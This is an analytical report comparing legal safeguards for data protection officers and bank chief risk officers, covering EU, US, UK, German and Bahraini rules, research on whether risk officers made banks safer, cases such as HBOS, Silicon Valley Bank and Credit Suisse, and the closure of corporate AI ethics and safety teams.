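Waldman took this argument from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, whose work underlies the idea of symbolic compliance. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do about it. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination policies. These measures could reduce discrimination, but it could also continue despite them. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges had come to treat these structures as evidence that an employer was complying, often without asking whether they worked, and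 that employers' own idea of compliance had thus become part of the law.

The same drift could happen in data protection. An authority that checks whether the DPO has a written job description, a budget and an annual slot with the board is checking structures, as many questions in the 2023 inquiry did. These questions are sensible, since a DPO without these things will struggle to do the job, but an organisation that complies only symbolically could answer them all correctly.

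Nobody has shown how often the legal requirement to have a DPO changes companies' decisions. The fieldwork shows that some privacy officers have considerable influence, but the surveys suggest that most DPOs lack the time and access those officers had. The case for the mandate is weaker on influence than on the other two outcomes.

### Will the mandate itself last?

The DPO post has survived very well so far. The EDPB cites a 2023 estimate that more than 700,000 organisations in the European Economic Area had registered a DPO. About 14% of respondents to the 2023 inquiry said that their organisation had appointed one without being required to. A company cannot abolish a compulsory DPO post unless a legislature removes the requirement, which several governments have considered.

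The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules on data protection officers (DPOs) after leaving the EU. In 2022 the government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have replaced the DPO with a "senior responsible individual" drawn from the organisation's senior management. Only public bodies and organisations whose processing was likely to put people at high risk would have needed one.

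The argument for giving the job to a senior manager is that she can change a decision that a DPO can only object to. But she may also have helped to make that decision, which is why the GDPR keeps the two roles apart. The British plan would have given the role more influence but less independence. It never took effect, because the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved before the July 2024 general election. The next government's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed many data protection rules but left the DPO in place.

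Germany has a national duty to appoint a DPO, with a threshold of 20 people. On 4 December 2025, the chancellor and the heads of the state governments decided to abolish this duty for private companies and rely on the GDPR's own rules, according to BvD (2025), the DPOs' professional association. The association objected that companies would keep all their other data protection duties and would have to buy advice from lawyers. The first point is correct, but the association has an obvious interest in making this argument.

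On 2 July 2026 the governing parties agreed on a milder plan, "reducing" the number of DPOs in small and medium-sized companies, with exceptions for sensitive areas such as health data, biometric data and systematic profiling, according to *Datenschutzreform der Koalition* by the legal publisher Haufe. The 20-person rule was still in force at that point.

In the same agreement, the parties also want the EU to exempt small and medium-sized companies from the GDPR altogether, which would remove the European duty to appoint a DPO at those companies along with the German one. Dachwitz (2026), in *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen*, reports that 99.3% of German companies counted as small or medium-sized in 2023. He quotes Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, who objected that the category includes both a craftsman with a list of customers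 and a small health company with large amounts of very sensitive data.

Germany cannot grant this exemption alone, because the GDPR applies directly in every member state. The German government is pressing for looser rules as member states negotiate the EU's "data omnibus", a package meant to simplify data law. According to Haufe, a European agreement is realistic by the end of the decade at the earliest. The EDPB has warned that even the more moderate proposals could gradually erode protection.

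On 2 December 2026, the German cabinet adopted key points for a reform of data protection supervision. Dachwitz (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*, reports that the key points would move the supervision of businesses from the 16 state authorities to the federal commissioner, and that they leave out the exemption for small companies. The government has also announced a 2027 reform of the Federal Data Protection Act, which contains the duty to appoint a DPO. According to *Datenschutz für Unternehmen*, by the news agency dpa-AFX, there was no bill yet for the new supervisory system.

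If Germany cuts back the duty, the regulators are unlikely to make up for the missing officers. Dachwitz writes that complaints already leave regulators hardly any time for their own inspections. The change would also weaken the position of DPOs whose companies keep them on voluntarily. They would probably lose the just-cause protection a year after the duty ended, judging by the federal labour court's ruling on shrinking companies.

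## How do banking rules protect chief risk officers?

Banking rules give a chief risk officer (CRO) more power over decisions than the GDPR gives a data protection officer (DPO), but less protection against dismissal. Most of the CRO rules in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Bahrain specify who must approve a CRO's removal, but none of them list acceptable reasons for it.

Supervisors wanted chief risk officers outside the business lines because banks earn money on loans before the losses appear. A mortgage brings in fees in its first year, but the borrower may not default until the fifth. If the person who checks mortgages works for the head of mortgage lending, each rejection may reduce her boss's bonus. Someone also has to add up risks across the bank, because its mortgage desk, bond traders and investment managers can each stay within their own limits while all three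 expose the bank to a fall in house prices.

After the 2008 crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, decided that large banks needed stronger risk management. According to its account in the Federal Register (2025), it began pressing them informally in 2010 and put its expectations into written guidelines in 2014.

### The European rule

The EU protects chief risk officers through Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, which member states must write into national law. The original version protected only the head of risk management, who had to be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for risk. A small or simple bank could give the role to another senior person who had no conflict of interest. The bank could not remove the head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory function,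 which the head could also approach directly.

Requiring the directors' prior approval stops a chief executive from removing a CRO alone, but it doesn't protect the CRO if the directors agree with the chief executive. Unlike the German rule for DPOs, Article 76 does not require just cause for removal, and it does not expressly forbid the directors to remove a CRO for raising objections.

In a German bank, the approving body is a separate supervisory board with no executives on it. In a bank with a single board, it usually consists of the non-executive directors. Supervisors could once authorise a chief executive to chair this body, so he might have led the discussion of his own request. Clifford Chance's *CRD6* (2024) explains that a 2024 revision of the directive ended that option.

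The revision also extended the protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. The Council of the EU's text requires all three functions to be independent of the bank's executives and senior managers, and able to directly warn the board in its supervisory function. At a smaller bank, the head of risk or compliance may have other tasks if she has the skills, the time and no conflict of interest, but no bank may combine internal audit with anything else. *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) gave member states until 10 January 2026 to write the revision into national law. They had to start applying it the next day, with later dates for some parts.

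At large banks, supervisors must now also be able to block the appointment of an unsuitable CRO or remove one already in the post, according to Clifford Chance. A bank counts as large if, for example, it has at least €30 billion in assets or is among the three largest in its country. This power can keep out a CRO whom the chief executive chose for being weak. But it only lets supervisors judge whether a CRO is suitable, so they cannot use it to stop the board from removing a good one.

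### May a CRO chair the credit committee?

The European Central Bank found that chief risk officers (CROs) in some countries chaired the committees that approve loans. It asked the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidance for banks and their supervisors, whether this was allowed. In the case it described, the committee decided by majority, and its regular members were the CRO, the head of the team responsible for the customer and a member of the staff who bring in new loans. The CRO was personally liable for the decisions, and the committee had no procedure for taking a dispute to the chief executive.

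The EBA's *Chief Risk Officer (CRO) Chairman Credit Risk Committee*, last updated in April 2022, says that a CRO may not chair a bank's credit risk committee. Approving loans is the job of the first line, the business side of the bank, and the chair is directly responsible for the committee's decisions. Suppose the committee lends €40 million to a hotel chain with the CRO's vote, and the chain later runs out of money. Her own department would have to explain why the bank made the loan, and she would probably want it to be lenient about a decision she supported.

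A chief risk officer (CRO) may attend the meetings where loans are decided. She cannot approve loans, but she can challenge them, object to them, or veto them if the bank has given her that right. The veto applies only to decisions made below the management body, which has ultimate responsibility for the bank. The bank must specify the scope of the veto, how others can appeal it, and how the management body gets involved. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines on lending, a bank that gives its CRO a veto should also consider giving one to other risk staff, so that someone can stop a bad loan at every level below the management body.

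Letting a CRO block loans but not approve them makes sense if the main danger is that she will defend loans she approved herself. She may also block good loans, but the staff who wanted to make them have strong reason to appeal. The Court of Justice used similar reasoning about DPOs' other duties in X-FAB.

The EBA gave its answer before the 2024 revision, but it would probably give the same answer today because the revision kept the requirement that risk management be independent of operations.

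### Two American rules

A large American banking group usually consists of a holding company and the bank it owns. The Federal Reserve regulates the holding company, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regulates the bank if it has a national charter. Each regulator has its own rules on chief risk officers.

The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements*, section 252.33 of its Regulation YY, applies to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. They must appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) who has managed risk at large, complex financial firms. The CRO reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so the chief executive cannot control what the committee hears from the CRO. The committee meets at least once a quarter, and its chair must not have worked for the company in the previous three years. The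 CRO's pay must be consistent with providing an objective assessment of risk, so a bonus tied to trading profits would be hard to defend.

Section 252.33 has no clause on removing the chief risk officer. If the chief executive dismissed the officer, the company would have to appoint another one with suitable experience, but this section would not require the chief executive to ask the board first.

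The heightened standards are guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for national banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They use the title "chief risk executive" for someone who leads an independent risk unit and ranks one level below the chief executive. The board or its risk committee approves her appointment, removal and annual pay. She has unrestricted access to the board, and nobody who runs a front-line unit may oversee her department.

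Under the guidelines, the risk department should also tell the chief executive and the board or its risk committee when its assessment differs significantly from a business unit's. If it differs from the chief executive's assessment, the department should tell the board or the committee. A CRO who takes such a disagreement to the directors can truthfully tell the chief executive that the OCC expects it, which makes an awkward conversation easier to start.

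Although most of the text is about what a bank "should" do, the OCC can take enforcement action under the statute behind the guidelines.

### Publicity in Bahrain, personal liability in the UK

The Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) makes it harder for banks to remove a chief risk officer (CRO) quietly. Under CBB's *HC-6.6.13* (2018), the board or its risk or audit committee must approve a CRO's dismissal. If the bank removes her "for any reason", it must disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with the CBB, so it can't avoid this duty by calling the removal a reorganisation. However, the bank doesn't have to publish its reasons, and a CRO who resigns under pressure may not count as removed. The disclosure can also hurt her job prospects, since future employers may see it.

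The United Kingdom relies more on personal accountability, through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. A chief risk officer needs the regulators' approval before she starts, and the bank must give the regulators a written statement of her responsibilities. The regulators can fine her or ban her from the industry if the bank breaks the rules in her area and they show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The chief executive and the heads of the main business lines face the same liability.

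A written objection can help a chief risk officer in an argument. If a head of trading goes ahead despite her objection and the trade later leads to a breach, the objection is evidence against him. It is also evidence in her favour, so she has a good reason to write it. But she may object too often, since regulators don't fine her for profits the bank never made.

In the UK, a bank needs its board's approval to remove its head of risk, under a rule that dates from the country's EU membership. The bank must also notify the regulators when a senior manager leaves her role.

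According to Clifford Chance, the EU's 2024 revision of its banking rules requires banks to draw up individual statements of responsibilities for their heads of risk, and national law must set a maximum fine of at least €5 million for individuals. If a breach continues, a daily penalty can run for up to six months, with a maximum of at least €50,000 a day.

The main differences between the rules are as follows:

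| | Who must approve her removal | Rule on her pay | Who outside the bank must hear of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Supervisory board function | Independent of the results of the units she checks | The supervisor, at significant banks, under EBA guidelines |
| US: Federal Reserve | No rule in section 252.33 | Consistent with objective risk assessment | No rule in section 252.33 |
| US: OCC | Board or its risk committee | Approved by the board or its risk committee | No rule in the heightened standards |
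| Bahrain | Board or its risk or audit committee | Approved by the remuneration committee | The public and the central bank |
| UK | Board | Independent of the results of the units she checks | The regulators |

### A worked example

Suppose a bank's traders want to insure investors against defaults by thirty airlines. The trade would earn the bank $60 million a year but could cost it $900 million if several airlines failed together. The chief risk officer opposes the trade because it would put the bank over its own limit on exposure to a single industry. The chief executive thinks she is too timid and decides to replace her.

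An EU bank cannot remove its chief risk officer without the approval of the management body in its supervisory function, and the officer can put their case to that body's members before the vote. If the bank is significant, the EBA's guidelines also expect it to inform the supervisor promptly of the removal and the main reasons for it. If the bank has given the officer a veto, the officer can stop a trading committee from approving a trade, but the management body can still approve it.

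At an American national bank with $900 billion in assets, a chief executive who wants to remove the chief risk officer (CRO) over a dispute needs the approval of the board or its risk committee. The directors should already know about the dispute, because guidelines from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency call on the risk department to tell them when it disagrees significantly with the chief executive. Neither those guidelines nor section 252.33 of the Federal Reserve's rules requires the bank to inform its regulator or the public of the removal. If the same person is also CRO of the holding company, section 252.33 does not require a vote before the chief executive removes them from that post.

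In Bahrain, the board or one of its committees must approve a chief risk officer's removal, and the bank must announce it and explain the reasons to the central bank. That explanation may be the officer's best protection. If she was removed during a dispute over an airline trade, for example, the central bank can ask about the trade as well.

A British chief executive who wants to remove a chief risk officer (CRO) needs the board's approval and has to find a successor whom the regulators will accept. The bank notifies the regulators that the CRO is leaving, and she can tell them her side of the story. If she had warned him about a trade, he also has to consider his own position in case the trade goes wrong and the regulators ask what he did about her warning.

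In all four places, a chief executive can have the chief risk officer removed if he persuades the directors. They may have worked with him for years, and they may be right to think that her judgement is poor. He might not need a vote on her removal. He could offer her a year's salary to resign, or leave her in place and ask the board to raise the bank's risk limit, so that a trade that exceeded it would then comply with the bank's rules.

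### Changes in 2025 and 2026

While the EU was extending its protection to more officers, the United States was moving to apply its standards to fewer banks. On 23 December 2025, the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026) reports that the number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* gives a fall from 31 to five, but it counts organisations, which can each own several banks.

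In its Federal Register notice, the OCC argued that the standards were extremely prescriptive and that only the largest and most complex banks posed enough risk to justify the burden. It said other banks could design risk roles to suit their own business, and their staff would have more time to carry out the bank's strategy. The OCC had considered a threshold of $500 billion but chose $700 billion to match a recent capital rule. It would keep the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex operations, though it expects to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances". It also asked whether to remove or adjust some of the risk department's responsibilities, which could affect even banks that remain covered.

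For a bank with $200 billion in assets, the proposal would end the OCC's requirement that the board or its risk committee approve the CRO's removal. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* notes that the Federal Reserve's standards may still apply to such banks, and that the OCC expects them to maintain robust risk management. But section 252.33 would not replace the lost approval requirement. The holding company would still need a CRO, but that CRO would be less protected from removal. Many boards would probably keep voting on removals out of habit, at least until a chief executive had a strong reason to avoid a vote.

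The OCC does not seem to have adopted the change by early September 2026, since the change is not on its list of that year's final rules (OCC, 2026). The list does include the repeal of separate guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from a crisis.

*OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that on 27 August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, told their examiners to focus on material financial risks. From 2 November, examiners can formally require a bank to correct a weakness only if it has caused material financial harm, could reasonably lead to such harm, or breaks a banking law (Mondaq, *OCC And FDIC Redefine "Unsafe Or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). Examiners can raise lesser weaknesses only as informal observations, which the bank does not have to report to its board.

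The new rule may reduce the support CROs get from bank examiners, though it does not concern CROs directly. When a chief executive ignores his CRO's warning about, say, poor data on commercial property loans, a formal letter from an examiner about the same problem can force the board to discuss it. Examiners will now give informal feedback instead of some of those letters. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

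The European Banking Authority (EBA) published its *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* in August 2025 to align its guidance with the revised directive. The draft keeps separate sections on the independence and resources of control functions. The European Association of Co-operative Banks objected to other parts in its *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD*. It argued that the EBA was going beyond the directive by asking for a written description of each supervisory board member's duties. It said these descriptions would duplicate existing documents and that regulators could later use them to tighten personal liability, which would make the posts less attractive.

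The UK is also reconsidering personal accountability. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that fewer senior roles should need regulators' advance approval. If the CRO's role were among those removed, a chief executive could appoint a more agreeable successor without a regulator first assessing whether that person was fit for the job.

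## Did chief risk officers make banks safer?

Banks that gave their risk managers high status and had an attentive board fared better in the 2007–08 crisis than other banks. But researchers have not found that a bank becomes safer when the law makes it appoint a chief risk officer (CRO), and none of the main studies tests the rules on removing one.

### Banks that chose strong risk management

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each company's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six parts concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the company had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief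 executive's. The other two concern the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% to 13.2% less tail risk the next year, depending on the statistical method. For an average bank, the share price would fall by about 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%, a modest improvement.

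In 2007 and 2008, banks with higher scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% less tail risk and a return on assets that was 89% higher relative to the average. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about these crisis figures because a simple comparison between banks may reflect other differences between them.

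The CRO may deserve only part of the credit. Under the researchers' broad definition, 40% of the banks had a CRO in 1994 and all did by 2008, so having one explains little about which banks did well in the crisis. When the researchers separated the parts of the score, the lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans in those years were associated mainly with the risk committee's experience and activity. The CRO's relative pay was associated with higher profits. High scores were also linked to smaller holdings of the riskier mortgage securities that were central to the crisis, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled more fully for bank size.

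*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined reporting lines, which lawmakers can regulate directly. It compared how American banks organised risk management in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly higher returns than other banks, while those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive had significantly lower returns. The results for return on equity were similar. Most of the other risk management features tested made no clear difference.

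This supports the idea that a chief executive who wants growth should not control what the directors hear about risk. But the study had data on the reporting line for only 85 of its 372 banks, mostly the larger ones. Share returns are also an imperfect measure of safety, because shareholders can lose a lot of money at a bank that was never close to failing.

Aebi and colleagues point out that a powerful chief risk officer may cost shareholders money in good years, because she turns down risks that rival banks profit from. A bank is therefore most tempted to weaken her position during a boom, when risks are building.

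### Why did banks with CROs hold more derivatives?

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, came to a less comfortable conclusion. They followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that appointing a CRO went with larger holdings of new and complex derivatives. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a company defaults on its debts.)

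They propose two explanations. One is that CROs had their own professional agenda. According to a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell thinks that CROs "rebranded themselves" by promising to raise profits, and saw a bank's margin for error as a waste of shareholders' money. Suppose a bank is willing to lose up to $100 million in a bad month and its current positions could lose $60 million. A cautious risk manager would keep the remaining $40 million as a safety margin, but a CRO who wants the highest return within the bank's risk limit would take on more risk, and derivatives are a convenient way to do that.

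The other explanation is moral licensing, people's tendency to allow themselves more freedom after doing something responsible. Pernell told the University of Toronto that appointing a senior executive to oversee risk may have led other managers to think someone else was managing it, so they paid less attention to the risks in their own departments.

Both explanations are plausible, but a bank might also hire a CRO because it already plans to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses had stronger risk functions, as one would expect if banks hired risk managers to deal with the risks they were taking on. Derivatives can also work as insurance, so a larger holding does not always mean a riskier bank.

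The three studies are more compatible than they seem. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin measured what happened when banks created the post, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much status it had and how active the board was. Creating the post could encourage risk-taking on average, even if a well-connected CRO with an attentive board reduces it. The result for reporting lines fits this explanation, since a CRO who depends on the chief executive has more reason to make herself useful to the business. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and high pay is an ambiguous sign of status, since a bank might pay its CRO well for stopping bad trades or for finding ways to approve them.

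### What happened when the law required a CRO

All three studies mainly cover banks that chose how to organise risk management, so it is hard to predict from them what a law would do. A cautious bank might refuse to buy risky mortgages and also pay its CRO well, while an aggressive bank might buy the mortgages and give its CRO little standing. The cautious bank would do better in a crisis, but perhaps only because it is cautious. A law that forced the aggressive bank to promote its CRO would not necessarily make its directors more cautious.

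Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that banks differ in this way. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. The researchers tried to address this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a culture that never changes. But a new chief executive might cut risk and promote the CRO in the same year. They therefore also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had improved theirs after 1998, and still found that higher scores went with lower risk. This result is reassuring only if banks of similar size had nothing else in common that affected their later risk.

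The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of July 2010, offered a better test. Its rules required listed banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a CRO by January 2015, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data from 2005 to 2015 to compare banks that had to create these functions with banks that already had them.

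Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose the daily swings in a bank's share price shrink from 3% to 2% after it has to appoint a CRO, while those at a bank that already had one shrink from 4% to 2%. By this method, the new CRO raised risk by one percentage point, even though the swings shrank at both banks. This is reasonable if the swings at both banks would have changed by the same amount without the new CRO.

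Risk fell in both groups after the Act, but it fell less at the banks that had to appoint a CRO. The researchers estimated that these appointments raised risk by about 23% of the typical level. The estimate is very fragile because it rests on only four banks, as 19 of the 23 banks above the threshold already had a CRO. The banks that already had the required functions had also seen a sharper rise in risk during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the CRO effect was no longer significant.

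The evidence on risk committees is stronger, since 14 banks had to create one and 38 already had one. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no effect on share-price swings, including when they compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it. They could not make this comparison for CROs because hardly any suitable banks were near the $50 billion threshold.

The researchers later extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis for CROs and committees. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that the new functions were associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the versions, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant difference in the other 83%. Chance alone could produce about 3% even if the functions had no effect.

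This is the best evidence on mandates, and it is discouraging. The researchers mention one possible reason, symbolic compliance, in which banks fill the post but give it no power. But they question how likely this is at banks that supervisors watch so closely. They also suggest that closer monitoring may have led some banks to cut their risks and others to find that they could safely take more.

However, the study can only measure the effect of creating a CRO post. The Federal Reserve required all 23 CROs, 19 existing and four new, to report directly to the risk committee, so comparing the banks would not reveal any safety gain they all shared from that requirement. The study also cannot show whether protection against dismissal works, because the rules did not restrict removal.

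Official inquiries and the investigation commissioned by Credit Suisse show in more detail how risk functions fail. Because these investigations follow disasters, they leave out cases in which a CRO talked a bank out of a bad trade.

### HBOS: a reorganisation removes the head of regulatory risk

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank. By his account, he warned its directors in 2004 that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. He lost his job late that year. In 2009, after Lloyds had taken over HBOS to prevent its collapse, Moore told a parliamentary committee that James Crosby, the chief executive in 2004, had dismissed him for raising these concerns.

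HBOS said it had reorganised its risk functions and no longer needed Moore's post. KPMG investigated his claims for the bank and did not support them, but it was also the bank's auditor. Moore brought a legal claim and settled it, so no court decided why he had lost his job.

No rule limited HBOS's power to remove Moore. Britain began requiring board approval years later, but that might not have saved Moore, since the directors may well have agreed with Crosby. In *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards accused the HBOS board of self-delusion and concluded that the bank's central risk function was weak by design.

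Germany's just-cause rule for data protection officers would have suited Moore's case better, because he could have kept his job without having to prove Crosby's motive for dismissing him.

Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS. His department handled compliance with the regulator's rules, including those on how staff sold products to the public. The Commission traced the heaviest losses to corporate lending, foreign lending and the bank's own investments. It also found that the later heads of group risk lacked experience of banking and credit risk. Limiting an officer's removal does not ensure that a successor will be qualified, or that anyone has authority over the division about to lose money.

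### Silicon Valley Bank: eight months without a CRO

Silicon Valley Bank's chief risk officer stopped doing the job in April 2022 and left the company in October. Her successor took over in December, according to the bank's proxy statement, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). The bank failed in March 2023.

The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Many of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed senior managers for not managing basic interest rate and liquidity risk, directors for not holding those managers to account, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

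The law required Silicon Valley Bank to have a CRO, but section 252.33 of the Federal Reserve's rules sets no deadline for filling a vacancy. The American rule on board approval did not apply because the bank had a state charter. A rule on removal might not have applied anyway if the bank and its CRO agreed that she should leave. A deadline for filling the vacancy, or a duty to name a qualified deputy at once, would have been more useful.

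Supervisors had a chance to press the bank about the vacancy on 31 May 2022, when the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's financial regulator sent the directors the results of a review of the board's effectiveness and the bank's risk management. The bank still did not have a new CRO in place until December.

The board's risk committee was meeting often, and a shareholders' lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal (2023) thought this made the lack of a CRO more notable. Ellul and Yerramilli count frequent meetings as a sign of strong oversight, and across many banks they may be. But a committee may also meet often because the bank is in trouble, and without a CRO it has to rely more on the executives whose decisions it is supposed to question.

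Nobody can know whether a CRO would have prevented the failure. The bank had bought many of the bonds while it still had one. By the middle of 2022, a CRO could have pressed the bank to raise capital or sell bonds at a loss, both of which become harder the longer a bank waits.

### Credit Suisse: the warnings stop below the top

Credit Suisse's chief risk officer sat on its executive board. The bank still lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos Capital Management, which invested one family's fortune, could not pay what it owed. Credit Suisse had earned less than $20 million from Archegos the previous year.

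Archegos used swaps, contracts under which the bank passed on the gains and losses on chosen shares in return for a fee. The bank usually bought the shares to cover itself and took a deposit from Archegos against losses. The deposit on many of the swaps was about 7.5% of the shares' value. If the shares fell by 20% and Archegos could not pay, the deposit would cover 7.5 percentage points of the loss and the bank would bear the other 12.5.

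The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for Credit Suisse's directors and published its findings in *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The firm found no fraud, but staff in both the business and risk departments had known for months that Archegos was exceeding its risk limits. A committee of senior managers discussed the client in September 2020 and again in early March 2021, but did not force it to provide enough extra money. The risk staff accepted repeated delays and did not take the matter to the top of the bank. Paul, Weiss also criticised the loss of experienced risk staff. In 2023, the Swiss regulator FINMA concluded that the bank had seriously and systematically violated financial market law in its dealings with Archegos.

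Protection against dismissal would have made little difference, since the CRO was not in dispute with the business over Archegos. The reporting line and the resources failed below the CRO. Even a CRO with unrestricted access to the board cannot warn it about problems her staff have not reported to her. A duty to report *disagreements* to the directors, like the one in the American heightened standards, might not have helped either, because the risk staff kept giving way. A duty to report any large breach of a limit that lasts more than, say, ten days would apply whether or not anyone was willing to argue.

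The CRO and the head of the investment bank left within weeks of the loss. A good rule on removing CROs has to allow it when their department has missed a danger of this size.

### How well has the role held up?

The CRO post has lasted, but mandates are only part of the reason. Most large American banks had a CRO before the law required one, partly because supervisors were already encouraging them to manage risk more carefully. A mandate may matter more in a long boom, when a bank would otherwise be tempted to drop the role. Even then, the required post can sit vacant, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank.

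There is much less evidence on CROs' job security. None of these studies counts how many CROs lost their jobs after objecting, and settlements like Moore's keep the reasons for a dismissal out of court. The usual safeguard is to require board approval for a dismissal, but this is weakest at a bank like HBOS, where the directors share the chief executive's optimism.

The evidence on chief risk officers' influence is better than that on data protection officers, because bank losses are easier to measure than privacy. It suggests that a chief risk officer's access to an informed and active board matters more than her title. Lawmakers can require that access, but they have much less control over whether directors want to hear from her.

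Changes to the American rules could eventually provide the missing test of protection against removal. If the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency raises its size threshold as proposed, about thirty banks will no longer have to ask their directors before removing a CRO. Researchers could then compare how long CROs stay in the job at those banks and at the few still covered, though the covered banks would all be much larger.

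## What happened to AI ethics and safety teams that no law required?

Most large American banks had a chief risk officer before the law required one, and they kept the post. By contrast, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI closed five well-known AI ethics and safety teams between 2023 and early 2026. Google kept a sixth, which lost both its leaders and came under new management. The companies usually moved team members to other jobs and rarely fired them.

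This section describes a team as closed if the company disbanded it, even if every member kept a job, and as reorganised if it continued under a new manager or in a different department.

| Team | What it did | What the company did | Where the staff went |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Ethical AI | Researched the harms of AI | Reorganised it in February 2021 | A larger responsible AI division |
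| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Helped designers apply the company's AI principles | Cut it in October 2022 and closed it in March 2023 | Most moved to other teams; about seven lost their jobs |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Oversaw the safety of AI products | Closed it in November 2023 | Mostly the generative AI product division |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Researched how to control AI smarter than people | Closed it in May 2024 | Other teams |
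| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for more powerful AI | Closed it in October 2024 | The chief economist's group and other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Promoted the company's mission | Closed it in early 2026 | Other teams |

Companies tend to explain these changes by arguing that safety work should happen throughout the company rather than in a separate team, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work the resources it needs and a say in decisions.

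Safety staff who move into product teams learn about plans earlier but lose independence. An engineer who moves from a central safety team to the group building an image generator hears about a new feature on the day someone proposes it, while the central team may hear about it only a week before launch. But she now works for the manager who promised the launch date. In the three lines model, she has moved from the second line to the first, and banking rules on risk managers exist largely to stop banks from making that move.

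### Google kept the team but lost its leaders

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which was part of Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research divisions. In 2020 Google executives objected to a paper criticising large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, and told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google authors' names. In early December, Gebru said Google had fired her by email. Google said it had accepted her resignation, as Grant and Bass reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021).

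Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and used software to search emails for signs of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of its network in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Google accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. If she did, she might have lost her job even as a legally protected officer. Google may also have wanted to remove a critic. The German rule for data protection officers would have let a court examine Google's reason for firing her, but no such rule covered Mitchell.

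The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put ten research teams, including Ethical AI, under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, according to VentureBeat. Croak said there was a lot of conflict in the field and that she wanted people to discuss it more diplomatically. The change took responsibilities away from Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell and whom they considered an ally. He resigned in April, Fortune (2021) reported.

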